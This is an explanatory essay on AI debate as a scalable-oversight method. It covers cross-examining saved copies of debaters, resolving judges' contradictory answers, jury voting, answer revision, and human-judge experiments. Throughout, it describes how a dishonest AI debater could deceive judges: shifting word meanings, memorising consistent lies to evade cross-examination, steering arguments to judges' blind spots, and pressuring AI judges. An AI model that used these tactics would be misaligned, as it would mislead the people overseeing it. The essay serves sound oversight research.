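Cross-examination does little harm to a debater with one settled account, because it gives the same answer whenever the question comes. If Alice has no settled account, all her options are risky. If her copy always picks the same meaning of an ambiguous term, Bob attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If the copy picks at random, Bob repeats the question until he has two conflicting answers. When two meanings are equally likely, ten attempts produce both answers 99.8 percent of the time.

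Alice can also refuse to commit, but Bob can then quote the refusal if she later relies on the point. Barnes and colleagues admit that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still succeed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds tools for inspecting an earlier copy's internal workings, which could make evasion harder.

The argument assumes that Bob can predict how Alice's copy will answer. Barnes and colleagues rely on this assumption, which is plausible when both debaters are copies of one model. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share activations, the model's internal signals. If Bob can't predict the answer, he has to know which word to ask about and ask before choosing his target.

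In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE, the limit of the original game, to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. When a computation's intermediate states are too long for the judge to read, Alice can only describe each one vaguely, and after a few rounds there may be exponentially many ways to interpret her descriptions. Bob then cannot tell which half of the computation contains the error. With cross-examination, he can ask a saved copy of Alice about any single bit of any state. If its answers are settled, Bob can proceed as though Alice had written out every state in full. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not cover obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find.

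In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" in a second sense, for Bob's challenge to a step of Alice's computation, as in the 23-bit game. No one questions an earlier copy of a debater in that game.

### Tracing a judge's contradiction

The published protocols use cross-examination to catch out a debater during a debate. Nobody has tested using it afterwards to explain a judge's contradictory answers.

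In the dosing case, an auditor would look for a word that the flagged answers share and find where Alice first used it. If all three debates began from the same opening statement, a copy of Alice saved right after that statement could answer for all of them. The auditor would ask the copy what "resemble" means, then compare its reply with what Alice told the judge in each debate. If she used two meanings, the judge's answers should be kept, each with its meaning attached: "resemble in age, yes" and "if they resemble in frailty, the results apply, yes". The answers would then no longer contradict each other, but Alice could no longer use them to support the rule, and any verdict that relied on that support should be reviewed.

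Even if Alice meant the same thing throughout, her wording may still be at fault, because the judge may have understood it differently. A saved copy of Alice can say what she meant but not how the judge understood her, and nobody can save a copy of the judge. Judges could instead write a few words, when they answer, about how they read the key term. A note written after the judge has heard about the contradiction would be much weaker evidence, because the judge would then know which reading is convenient.

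Some ambiguous words come from neither debater. In the discussion below the writeup, one of the researchers suggests that the meaning of the original question depends on how the person who asked it would clarify it, but is unsure whether that clarification should draw on things the person did not know at the time. An auditor who writes extra questions for the judge can also introduce ambiguous words, so the auditor's definitions should also be recorded before the judge answers.

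### Why people cannot fully imitate it

A human debater cannot forget the last twenty minutes. Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes, and both lose something.

One method is backtracking. If Alice's answer surprises Bob, the players return to the round in which she made the statement in question, she specifies what it means, and they replay the debate from there. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each player has correctly predicted the answers that mattered. But a player who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back, so the method requires good faith from both players, including the one playing the liar.

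The other substitute gives each debater a teammate who waits outside. When Bob suspects that Alice has shifted her meaning, Alice's teammate comes in, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question as Alice. Bob's teammate then sees both answers and guesses which one came from Alice's teammate. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. If Alice has not shifted her meaning, the two answers should look alike, and Bob's teammate should do no better than chance.

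The researchers had not tested this version, and a reader of the writeup soon found a flaw. A coin toss still wins half the time, so a debating team that expects to win only 30 percent of the time should always issue a challenge, however honest its opponent is. A simpler problem is that Alice's teammate is another person, who knows different things and speaks differently, so the two may disagree even if Alice has been consistent.

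### Honest mismatches and consistent falsehoods

Honest debaters don't always phrase things the same way. An honest Alice who is asked what "resemble" covers might usually say "age and kidney function" and occasionally just "age". The OpenAI rules let Bob ask the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer he likes. If one answer in ten departs from the usual one, he will find at least one such answer 65 percent of the time. If only one in fifty does, he will still find one 18 percent of the time. A rule that penalised every mismatch would therefore often punish honest debaters. Showing the judge all ten answers would help, because the judge could then tell a nine-to-one split from an even one.

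Someone also has to decide what counts as a mismatch. A commenter on the writeup gives the example of "dog" and "canine", which are the same answer for most purposes but not for all. Restricting the questions to yes or no avoids that judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the debate so far and asks whether a proposition is true or false. But debaters can still exploit yes/no questions. Alice could always say yes, which makes her consistent without committing her to any view. Bob could ask something so obscure that even an honest debater would answer it differently each time. The commenters suggest randomly reversing the question to counter the first trick, but have no full answer to the second.

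A better test may be whether the difference in wording matters to the argument. If replacing "age and kidney function" with "age" leaves every step as strong as before, the mismatch is only stylistic. If a step no longer holds, the judge should see the mismatch. No published protocol defines a mismatch this way, and applying the test would require judgement, possibly from the same judge.

Consistent answers can also be false. Alice could claim from the outset that the participants were as frail as typical patients over 65, and repeat it to every questioner. Cross-examination would then give Bob a definite claim to challenge, but he would still need evidence from the trial to refute it.

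An account can even be accurate and consistent yet still steer the judge. In Holland and colleagues' example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe and chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked to decide. Their mathematical model uses the 2023 protocol in which Alice states probabilities. If her bias is less than one eighth of the discrepancy that would make Bob object, it has almost no effect on her chance of winning, yet over many rounds it can convey a good deal of information. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average bias over recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds lets him detect a bias ten times smaller, but gives the judge more to check. The same idea could help with wording, since many slight shifts in one direction are more suspicious than a single large one.

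Training rewards a dishonest debater for agreeing with its own earlier copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to coordinate. They suspect that such a game has no stable solution, so training could behave strangely.

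### Does the penalty presuppose an honest debater?

In the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a post from August 2024, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that cross-examination does not hurt an honest strategy. A critic writing as bhauth objected that this assumes developers already have an honest strategy, which debate is supposed to produce. If they had one, bhauth reasoned, they could use it to answer the question without a debate.

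Shah replied that nobody needs to have an honest debater in advance. Theorems about debate show that, under certain rules, answering honestly does at least as well as any other strategy. Penalising inconsistency gives an advantage to any debater that happens to be honest, so training should push debaters towards honesty.

That answers the objection that the argument is circular. A rule can reward honesty before any honest debater exists, just as a prize can be offered for a proof before anyone has found it. But the answer also depends on two conditions: training has to find the honest strategy, and an honest debater has to be penalised less than a careful liar. The figures for repeated questioning show how the second condition could fail. If honest debaters vary their wording and liars memorise theirs, the liars are penalised less.

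The critic added that the debater now has two goals, to persuade the judge and to keep its position on every sub-argument, and that it is unclear how to weigh them. For example, if five sub-arguments depend on one inconsistency, it could count once or five times. Shah pointed to the wider literature, and the exchange ended without a scoring rule. For a judge's flagged answers, the sensible choice would be to count a shared cause once, because one mistaken answer can explain a dozen contradictory triples.

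### Asking which answer is better

The OpenAI team also changed what it asked the judge. Under the rules in the writeup, the judge decides whether a claim together with an objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone, rather than whether the claim is true.

Asking judges whether a claim is better with an objection, instead of whether it is true, reduces the problems that vague words create. For example, a judge who is asked whether it is true that the participants resemble patients over 65 has to decide what "resemble" means. The judge can agree that the claim is better with the objection "in age, but not in frailty" without making that decision.

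Some of the judge's answers are harder to check against each other when the judge compares a claim with an objection instead of deciding whether the claim is true. A judge who prefers a claim to a poor objection, and later prefers a good objection to the same claim, has not contradicted themselves. Checks that rely on truth, such as asking the opposite question or asking about "A and B", therefore don't apply directly. To use these stronger checks, an auditor would have to ask the judge separately whether the claim is true, with its terms defined. Repeating the comparison, swapping the order and looking for circular preferences still work.

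### Where the evidence stands

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and they give worked examples. They do not report how often judges were right with and without it. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, which consisted largely of trying out rules and changing them when someone found a way to cheat.

In the later study *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated in free text, quoted evidence and took questions from the judge. A judge could ask what a word meant, but the debater who answered knew how the debate had gone. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* notes that this study and other recent human experiments did not use cross-examination. It calls for researchers to try to replicate the benefit of cross-examination, but says that no design can fully reproduce a snapshot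 of a human debater's mind.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled the gap. In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the instructions set three rounds of argument and required each AI debater to stay consistent with its assigned statement, but did not provide for questioning an earlier copy of a debater. A debater could have followed these instructions while changing the meaning of a word between rounds.

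That kind of study would now be a good place for the test, because researchers can return AI debaters to an earlier point, while the judges can still be people. The researchers could allow questions to saved copies of the debaters in half of the debates and not in the other half, using the same topics and judges of similar ability. They could measure the judges' accuracy and count how many contradictions between a judge's answers disappear when the disputed word in each answer is read with the meaning the debater gave it.

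## Resolving a contradiction and deciding whether the judge may revise

Some contradictions will remain after an auditor has settled the meaning of every disputed word. Finding which answer is wrong may take an expert's time or a new debate, so the auditor should first check whether the contradiction could change the verdict. No published debate protocol appears to include this check, but it requires only the judge's answers and a record of how the verdict depends on them.

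### Recomputing the verdict

The auditor lists every consistent set of answers to the flagged questions and works out the verdict under each. If the verdict is always the same, the auditor records the contradiction and moves on.

In the dosing case, the rule is safe for patients over 65 only if the trial found no excess of serious side effects, its results apply to patients over 65 in general, and frail patients need no separate adjustment. Suppose the auditor has confirmed that "resemble" meant that the results apply to all patients over 65, including frail ones. The judge accepted that claim. The judge also accepted that the trial left out most frail patients, so its results do not carry over to them. There are three consistent ways to change these answers:

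- The judge keeps the answer about resemblance and withdraws the one about frailty. All the sub-claims stand, and Alice wins.
- The judge keeps the answer about frailty and withdraws the one about resemblance. Bob wins.
- The judge withdraws both, perhaps because the results do carry over to frail patients but not to people who take several other medicines. Bob wins.

The contradiction matters because Alice wins under one repair and Bob wins under the other two. Suppose the judge had also found, in an answer nobody disputes, that the trial showed an excess of serious side effects. Bob would then win under all three repairs, and the judge could reach a verdict without settling the question of frailty.

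The list can get long, since ten yes/no answers have 1,024 combinations. An auditor could save work by considering only the repairs that change the fewest answers, but this can miss one that matters. Suppose the evidence covers frail patients if either the trial included enough of them or a second study tested the dose on them. The judge says yes to each condition, but no when asked whether both are true. Changing any one answer removes the contradiction and leaves at least one condition true, so the evidence still covers frail patients. But both conditions could be false, which takes two changes, and then the evidence does not cover frail patients. If the judge errs at random on 10 percent of answers and the four consistent sets were equally likely beforehand, the chance that both conditions are false is about 4 percent. Whether that is small enough to ignore depends on how much harm a wrong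 verdict would do.

Probabilities work the same way. In the textile plant example, a judge directly estimated the chance of closure at 45 percent, but the judge's estimates for the parts implied 30.7 percent. Both figures lead to the same verdict if the debate was about whether the plant is more likely than not to close, but to different verdicts if it was about whether the chance is above 40 percent.

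When the verdict serves as a training reward, the auditor should recompute the reward as well as the winner. In the scheme that Kenton and colleagues used, Alice's reward was her share of eight votes. If she has six votes and loses one, she still wins, but her reward falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

Recomputing from the transcript assumes that the debate would have gone the same way with a different answer, and often it wouldn't have. Bob attacked the rule on frailty because he expected the judge to agree with him. If the judge withdraws that answer, recomputing makes Alice the winner, although Bob might have won by attacking the sub-claim about side effects. The fair course is to return the debate to the point where Bob chose his target and let him choose again.

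The test can also miss errors that have a common cause. A judge who got the frailty question wrong because they misunderstand kidney function may have made the same mistake in answers that nobody flagged. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine sub-tasks whose uncertainties are correlated. An auditor can at least look for other answers that rely on the same belief and vary them together with the flagged ones.

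### Ways to settle a contradiction that matters

The simplest remedy is to ask again and give the judge more time. More time should fix some kinds of error. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists the causes of error, sometimes more than one per debate, for every human debate in which the judge picked the wrong answer. It reports that the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38 percent of these debates, ended the debate after a single round in 25 percent, and misread the question in 17 percent.

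More time will not help a judge who is wrong about kidney function, but a specialist might. A reply in the comments on UK AISI's post about systematic errors suggests that teams with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers in some cases. Both are expensive, and one slow answer takes the place of several quick ones. AISI's research agenda lists as an open question whether extra time helps or hurts overall, given that it reduces the amount of training data. The agenda also cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard. A judge who finds two arguments almost equally good may still be unable to choose between them after another hour.

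Another option is to show the judge both answers side by side, with the original wording and the reasons the judge gave. This takes little effort, and the judge may see at once that one answer was a slip. The judge can also explain if the answers do not actually conflict, which the auditor may have overlooked. However, the judge may keep whichever answer is more recent or easier to defend, or may remove the contradiction by inventing a distinction that they did not have in mind at the time. The judge should therefore be free to withdraw both answers or remain undecided, and the auditor should not hint at which answer looks wrong.

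The debaters could also hold a new debate about the conflict, in which Alice defends one answer and Bob the other. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, allow debaters to point out biases that might mislead the judge. They hope that a judge who is biased but willing to adjust could then reach unbiased verdicts. But they also describe a judge with strong confirmation bias, who accepts misleading evidence and rejects any argument against it. They guess that debate would improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the weaknesses of those below it.

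A judge who has just contradicted themselves on frailty may be below that threshold for the topic, so it would be safer to give the new debate to a different judge. Each contradiction should also lead to at most one such debate, because every debate ends in another leaf question and could produce another contradiction.

If none of this works, the protocol can end without a verdict, and a decision about a dosing rule can usually wait for more evidence. Irving and Askell regard inaction as a safe fallback in most cases that matter for long-term safety, but they acknowledge exceptions, such as when a driver's brakes have failed and the driver must immediately swerve left or right. When a question depends on a disagreement between people, they suggest that an AI system should either choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

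A missing verdict still affects the debaters in training. If it counts as half a win for each side, a debater who expects to lose gains by provoking a contradiction. Leaving the debate out of training removes that incentive, but it also removes the topics on which judges are least reliable, so the system gets less practice on the questions where people most need its help. Developers would at least need to track which topics are dropped.

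### Asking more judges

The remaining remedy is to put the question to several people. Suppose three judges answer separately and each is right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Three judges are therefore right 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one. But this assumes that their errors are independent. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70 percent of the time. And if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, three independent judges are worse than one, at 35.2 percent. Condorcet's jury theorem covers both the gain and the loss in accuracy from adding independent judges, and Irving and Askell warn that majority votes can turn weakly bad judgements into worse ones.

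In most juries, the jurors' errors are correlated but not identical. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for these cases. Each question has its own probability of being answered correctly, because some questions are harder for everyone. That probability follows a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the jurors' average accuracy, *s* = 1/ρ − 1, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies the formula with a correlation of 0.2 and compares the result with those for independent and identical errors.

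| Jury | Each juror right 70% of the time | Each juror right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70% | 40% |
| Three, independent errors | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| Nine, independent errors | 90.1% | 26.7% |
| Nine, correlation of 0.2 | 78.4% | 35.0% |
| Any number, identical errors | 70% | 40% |

A modest correlation of 0.2 between jurors makes nine of them about as good as three independent ones. AI judges often do even worse. In one test, the smallest model was right 46.3 percent of the time alone and 48.2 percent with five votes. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten three-member juries from a pool of five AI judges, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best AI judge did better alone than the whole panel, because the others mostly added redundant and weaker votes.

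People may have more varied weaknesses than AI models, but experts can also all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues recall that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the ether, a medium thought to carry light waves, without evidence for it. A jury of those physicists would probably have voted for the ether whatever its size. Jurors in a debate have another reason to make the same mistake, because they all read the same arguments from the same two debaters.

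Konstantinos Voudouris, the cognitive scientist on UK AISI's alignment team, made the case for debate by jury in his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026). He argued that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. A jury partly remedies this if the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but when jurors share a bias, adding up their votes can amplify the error.

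Jurors with different blind spots can protect a verdict. Suppose one juror is right on only 40 percent of questions about frailty, while the other two are right on 80 percent. If the first juror were the only judge, Bob could attack on frailty and usually get the answer he wanted, true or not. With all three voting independently, the majority is right 76.8 percent of the time. If all three were right only 40 percent of the time, the jury would do worse than the single judge, and Bob would have even more reason to attack on frailty.

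A jury's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Carro and colleagues cite a related paper in which Voudouris and two co-authors argue that a jury must be reliable on the claims a hostile debater could lead it to. A jury that is right on 90 percent of medical questions offers little protection if the other 10 percent all concern frailty. The paper also leaves open several questions about jury design, including how to use jurors' confidence, whether they should talk before voting and whether some of them could be AI systems. The next section describes early tests of voting and discussion with real judges.

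Even unanimous agreement may be less reassuring than it seems. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts and committees that a powerful outsider might force to agree. Unanimity there can be a sign of capture, so a rule that protects the court does not convict on a unanimous vote. Nobody forces a debate jury to agree, but a debater who has found an argument that fools everyone would also produce a unanimous vote. Easy questions produce unanimous votes too, so throwing out every unanimous answer would be a mistake. But on a hard question that has already caused a contradiction, a unanimous vote should not settle the answer unless the jurors can point to evidence.

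A jury can also contradict itself even when every juror is consistent. Suppose three jurors consider whether the trial found no excess of side effects, whether its results apply to patients over 65, and whether both claims are true. The first juror accepts both claims, the second accepts only the claim about side effects, and the third accepts only the claim about patients over 65. A majority then accepts each claim, but a majority also denies that both are true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The winner of the debate depends on how the jury votes, since Alice wins if it votes on each claim separately and Bob wins if it votes on the two together.

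Asking more judges therefore does not guarantee a consistent set of answers. The organisers need to decide before the debate which votes count. The natural choice is to count votes on the parts of a question, because debate exists for cases where people cannot judge the whole question. But then the jury's answer to the whole question should not trigger a flag by itself, and the auditor should look for contradictions within each juror's answers.

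### When may the judge change an answer?

Every remedy that involves asking the original judge again raises the question of whether the new answer replaces the old one. Published debate protocols mostly don't specify this. Three rules seem possible, and they differ mainly in how much work a changed answer creates.

| Rule | What the judge can change | What someone has to recompute |
|---|---|---|
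| No changes | Nothing | Nothing, but unresolved contradictions may block a verdict |
| Changes before the verdict only | Answers in debates that are still open | The rest of the debate after the changed answer, then the verdict |
| Changes at any time, with reasons recorded | Any answer | Every verdict that used the answer, the rewards based on those verdicts, and any model trained on them |

If the judge can never change an answer, debaters have no reason to keep arguing a point after they lose it, and any mistake the judge makes is permanent. The auditor can still withhold the verdict, or ask other people and count the judge's original answer as one vote among several.

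If the judge may revise answers only until the verdict, a revision requires reworking only the current debate. When the judge withdraws an answer, the debaters return to that point and continue from there, because everything they said afterwards may have depended on it. No training needs correcting, because no reward has been given yet.

The blog post *LLM-judged policy debates* outlines a process in which an AI judge must repeatedly reconsider its position. The judge first writes down its initial position in up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. After each round of arguments, it publishes an analysis and a new position, and the last position is the verdict. This record is useful because readers can see which argument came before each change. The author expects three rounds to be enough to move the judge from conventional wisdom to what experts know. One commenter objects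 that AI judges are too easy to manipulate and that the contest would become a search for phrases that sway them.

When contradictions span several debates, a rule that forbids changes after the verdict favours the earlier answer simply because it came first. If the debate about resemblance has closed and the debate about frailty is still open, the judge can withdraw only the answer about frailty. To avoid this, organisers could hold the verdicts of related debates until an auditor has compared the answers, then release them together. The delay would be inconvenient in training, where thousands of debates may be running at once, but organisers would need to hold only the verdicts of debates on the same topic.

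Allowing changes at any time removes that bias but creates the most work. Suppose a judge withdraws the frailty answer after 40 verdicts have relied on it. The auditor repeats the recomputation test for all 40 and finds that 12 of them change, which means the debaters have already learned from 12 wrong rewards. Developers could restore a copy of the system from before the earliest of these and train it again, which is thorough but takes a lot of computation. They could also continue training with the corrected rewards, which takes less computation but may not undo everything the debaters learned from the wrong ones. If a separate model predicts the judge's verdicts, it also needs retraining, because it may have applied the withdrawn answer to debates that no person saw.

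All of this requires the system to store which verdicts used each answer and which rewards came from each verdict. The system should also keep the original answers alongside the revisions. If revisions overwrote them, a judge who had corrected 50 contradictions would look as reliable as one who had never made any, and the auditor could no longer estimate how often the judge errs.

### Corrections and second chances

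One argument for letting the judge revise is that people make mistakes, and a protocol that exposes a mistake should allow the judge to correct it. Another is that a judge who knows an answer is final may become too cautious to commit to anything.

But a debater who has lost a point will use any procedure that reopens it. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Being able to reopen an answer gives debaters another way to exploit the judge.

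Whether reconsidering corrects more answers than it spoils depends on how accurate the answers were initially. Suppose 90 percent of a judge's answers are right, and reconsidering corrects 60 percent of the wrong ones. If it also overturns 5 percent of the right ones, accuracy rises to 91.5 percent. If it overturns 10 percent of them, accuracy falls to 87 percent, because the judge started with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

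Reconsideration works much better when it is limited to flagged answers. In the earlier example of a judge who errs at random on 10 percent of questions, half of the first answers that a single repetition flagged were wrong. Reconsidering these answers therefore helps as long as it corrects wrong ones more often than it overturns right ones. If the judge again corrects 60 percent of the wrong answers and overturns 10 percent of the right ones, accuracy on the flagged answers rises from 50 to 75 percent. A judge should therefore be able to revise flagged answers but should not be prompted to reconsider all the others.

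These figures rest on the assumption that judges who reconsider usually move towards the truth, but under pressure they may not. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), when AI judges changed their verdicts under pressure, they moved away from the right answer 56 to 63 percent of the time at most levels of pressure and 70 percent of the time at the highest. Whether people behave the same way needs to be tested, but the result is a reason to keep the losing debater away from the judge while the judge reconsiders.

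Repeated attempts to get a judgement revised are especially dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of overturning a correct answer, ten attempts have about a 40 percent chance of overturning it at least once. A sensible rule would allow one review per contradiction and let an auditor, rather than a debater, decide when to start it.

If the debaters do take part, both should be able to reply after any revision and before the judge decides. In the error analysis from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 8 percent of the debates with a wrong verdict ended right after the judge changed sides. One more reply might have prevented some of these errors.

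### Which answer gives way?

The order of the questions can influence which answer the judge withdraws. Suppose Alice gets the judge to agree that the trial's results apply to patients over 65 in general. When Bob later raises frailty, she can remind the judge of that answer, and a judge who wants to seem consistent may reject Bob's point for that reason alone. If Bob had asked about frailty first, the same judge might have rejected Alice's claim. The judge would be consistent in both cases but wrong in one, and the debater who controlled the order would have determined whether the judge was right.

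An auditor can test for this by giving the two questions to several people who haven't seen the debate. Half answer the resemblance question first, and the other half answer the frailty question first. If most people in both groups give up the same answer, the order probably isn't responsible. If each group keeps whichever answer it gave first, the reviews have only measured the effect of order, and the contradiction remains unresolved.

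With a single judge, the auditor can show both answers on one page, in random order and without dates. This only partly works, because the judge may remember which came first. No published debate protocol appears to specify this procedure. It would matter most when the judge cannot revise answers after the verdict, since that rule already favours earlier answers.

### When neither answer is a mistake

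Every contradiction so far has contained an error of fact, but answers to questions of value can conflict without one. In one debate, the judge agrees that doctors should never expose patients over 80 to an avoidable added risk of falling. In another, the judge accepts the new dose for a patient of 84, even though it raises the chance of a serious fall by 1 in 200, because it lowers the chance of a stroke by 1 in 50. The general principle may be too strict, or the judge may have accepted the exception too quickly.

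Expert judgement can be just as unsettled. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Their example of a fuzzy sub-task is deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to whether a more advanced system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They write that debate and similar protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on every sub-task. In practice, experts will still disagree on some leaf questions.

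Breaking up the problem can still help if people judge each part more reliably than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training judges carefully, designing interfaces that point reviewers to the important decisions, and using structured discussion methods such as Delphi, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing what the group thinks. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better human judgement will be enough.

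A fuzzy question can still have a right answer. Whether a system is scheming is a matter of fact, even if experts disagree about how much an experiment reveals. The right answer to other questions depends on who is judging. Irving and Askell give the example of a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. The right amount may vary between communities, so two jurors from different places can disagree without either being mistaken. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise treat biased, context-sensitive judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision.

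An auditor should therefore ask whether any evidence could settle a flagged contradiction. If seeing the trial's list of participants would change the judge's mind about frailty, someone should get the list. If no evidence would change the judge's view of falls and strokes, more expertise won't help. The figure of 78.4 percent, which is the chance that a majority finds the right answer, also stops being meaningful, because there may be no right answer. The protocol should then report the vote only as what most jurors prefer. A two-to-one vote about values is a reason to record the minority's view, since training on the majority's answer alone would teach the system that the matter was settled.

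### Making judgements fit, or living with the misfit

Philosophers resolve conflicts between a principle and a judgement about a case by adjusting each in the light of the other until the two fit together. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. The judge in the dosing debates might first relax the principle, so that doctors may add a risk if the same patient gains a larger benefit. The auditor then tries it on a new case, in which the added risk saves the hospital money but does the patient no good. The judge rejects this, as the revised principle requires. In a third case, the benefit is larger but the patient has refused the drug. The judge rejects this too, although the principle allows it, so the principle needs another change.

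This treats a contradiction as information. Each change makes the principle more precise, and the auditor can use the new version to check other answers. But it can be slow, because each change may reopen old verdicts. The outcome may also depend on where the judge starts. A judge who begins with the case of the 84-year-old may end up with a more permissive principle than one who begins with the patient who refused. Debaters who choose the cases can therefore influence the final principle, just as they can influence the answers to factual questions by choosing the order in which they are asked.

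Irving and Askell use the term for an idealised end point: the answers people would give if they knew about their own biases, had all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. Alignment could then mean acting on those answers, and debate is an attempt to approximate them without the unlimited time. Irving and Askell doubt, however, that the idea is well defined for real people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such agent, removing the errors one by one need not lead to any particular set of answers. Irving and Askell also expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing even in equilibrium.

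The opposing view is that oversight should tolerate human inconsistency instead of trying to remove it. People are inconsistent even in calm, neutral settings, and their conclusions can depend on what they read first. Some may also regard their quick reactions as part of what they value, not as noise around a more considered judgement. On this view, an AI system should learn an account of human values that holds up even though people contradict themselves and each other. It is difficult to know whether the system has done so, because the person checking what it learned will have the same inconsistencies.

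For questions of fact, there is little reason to tolerate a contradiction once it changes the verdict. The trial either included enough frail patients or it didn't, and a protocol that leaves the conflict unresolved lets Bob exploit it. For questions of value, forcing the judge to choose may only produce an answer that reflects the last argument they heard. Mutual adjustment is worth trying when the judge recognises the revised principle as their own. Otherwise it is better to keep both answers and look for a decision acceptable under either.

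The auditor can narrow or qualify the claim, then use the recomputation test to check whether the verdict still depends on which answer the judge gives up. In the dosing case, the claim that the rule is safe for all patients over 65 fails this test. A rule limited to patients over 65 who are not frail might pass, if the remaining evidence supports it. For patients over 80, a doctor could explain the added risk of falls and the lower risk of stroke and let each patient decide. The judge would then not have to settle how much a fall should count against a stroke for everyone.

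## What experiments show about judges changing their answers

Letting judges revise their answers helps only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Experimenters have measured this by asking people a question, showing them a debate and asking again. Some people change a wrong answer to the right one, and others do the reverse. Final accuracy alone may not reveal these changes, because a judge who corrects ten answers and spoils ten others ends with the same score they started with.

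### Before and after a debate

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of 507, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes, each with ten subtopics. The main test had four steps:

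1. The participant chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that they have not.
2. The participant chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. Either the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, or it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.
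3. The participant read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the specific statements. In the consultancy condition, the participant instead questioned a single AI, which defended an assigned statement that could be right or wrong.
4. The participant answered the specific question again and gave a new confidence rating.

Each person judged only one debate, so nothing they learned in one debate could affect their answers in another.

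Among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate and then answered it again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The published percentages correspond to 19 people changing from a wrong answer to a right one and 4 from right to wrong after debate, compared with 16 and 18 after consultancy.

Guessing could explain part of the rise. The debate group started below 50 percent, so people who guessed again would have improved on average. If the switches had nothing to do with the truth, about 59 percent of them would have been corrections, because 54 of the 92 people started with the wrong answer. The actual share was 83 percent, and a share that high would occur by chance only one or two percent of the time. Debate therefore probably helped, but the study had no group that answered twice without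 reading anything, so it could not measure the effect of guessing directly.

The final scores are weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. They differ by nine points, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time in groups this small.

People who started with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20.0 to 44.4 percent correct, though they were still wrong more often than right. Those who started with the right general belief went from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. The first group's larger gain doesn't show that debate works better on people with mistaken beliefs, because that group had more wrong answers to correct. Both groups corrected almost the same share of their wrong answers, 13 of 36 in the first group and 6 of 18 in the second.

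### Keeping right answers

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Together, these participants judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies about claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

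The table shows how many right answers judges gave up and how many wrong ones they corrected, calculated from the percentages in the two studies.

| Study and condition | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
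| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

In both studies, judges corrected about the same share of their wrong answers after debate as after consultancy. Debate's advantage was that judges gave up far fewer right answers.

Consultants who defend the wrong answer probably persuade judges because nobody argues against them. In the COVID-19 study, judges who were right switched to the wrong answer about half the time when a consultant argued for it, while judges who were wrong switched to the right answer three times out of four when a consultant argued for that. This supports letting both debaters reply whenever a judge reopens an answer.

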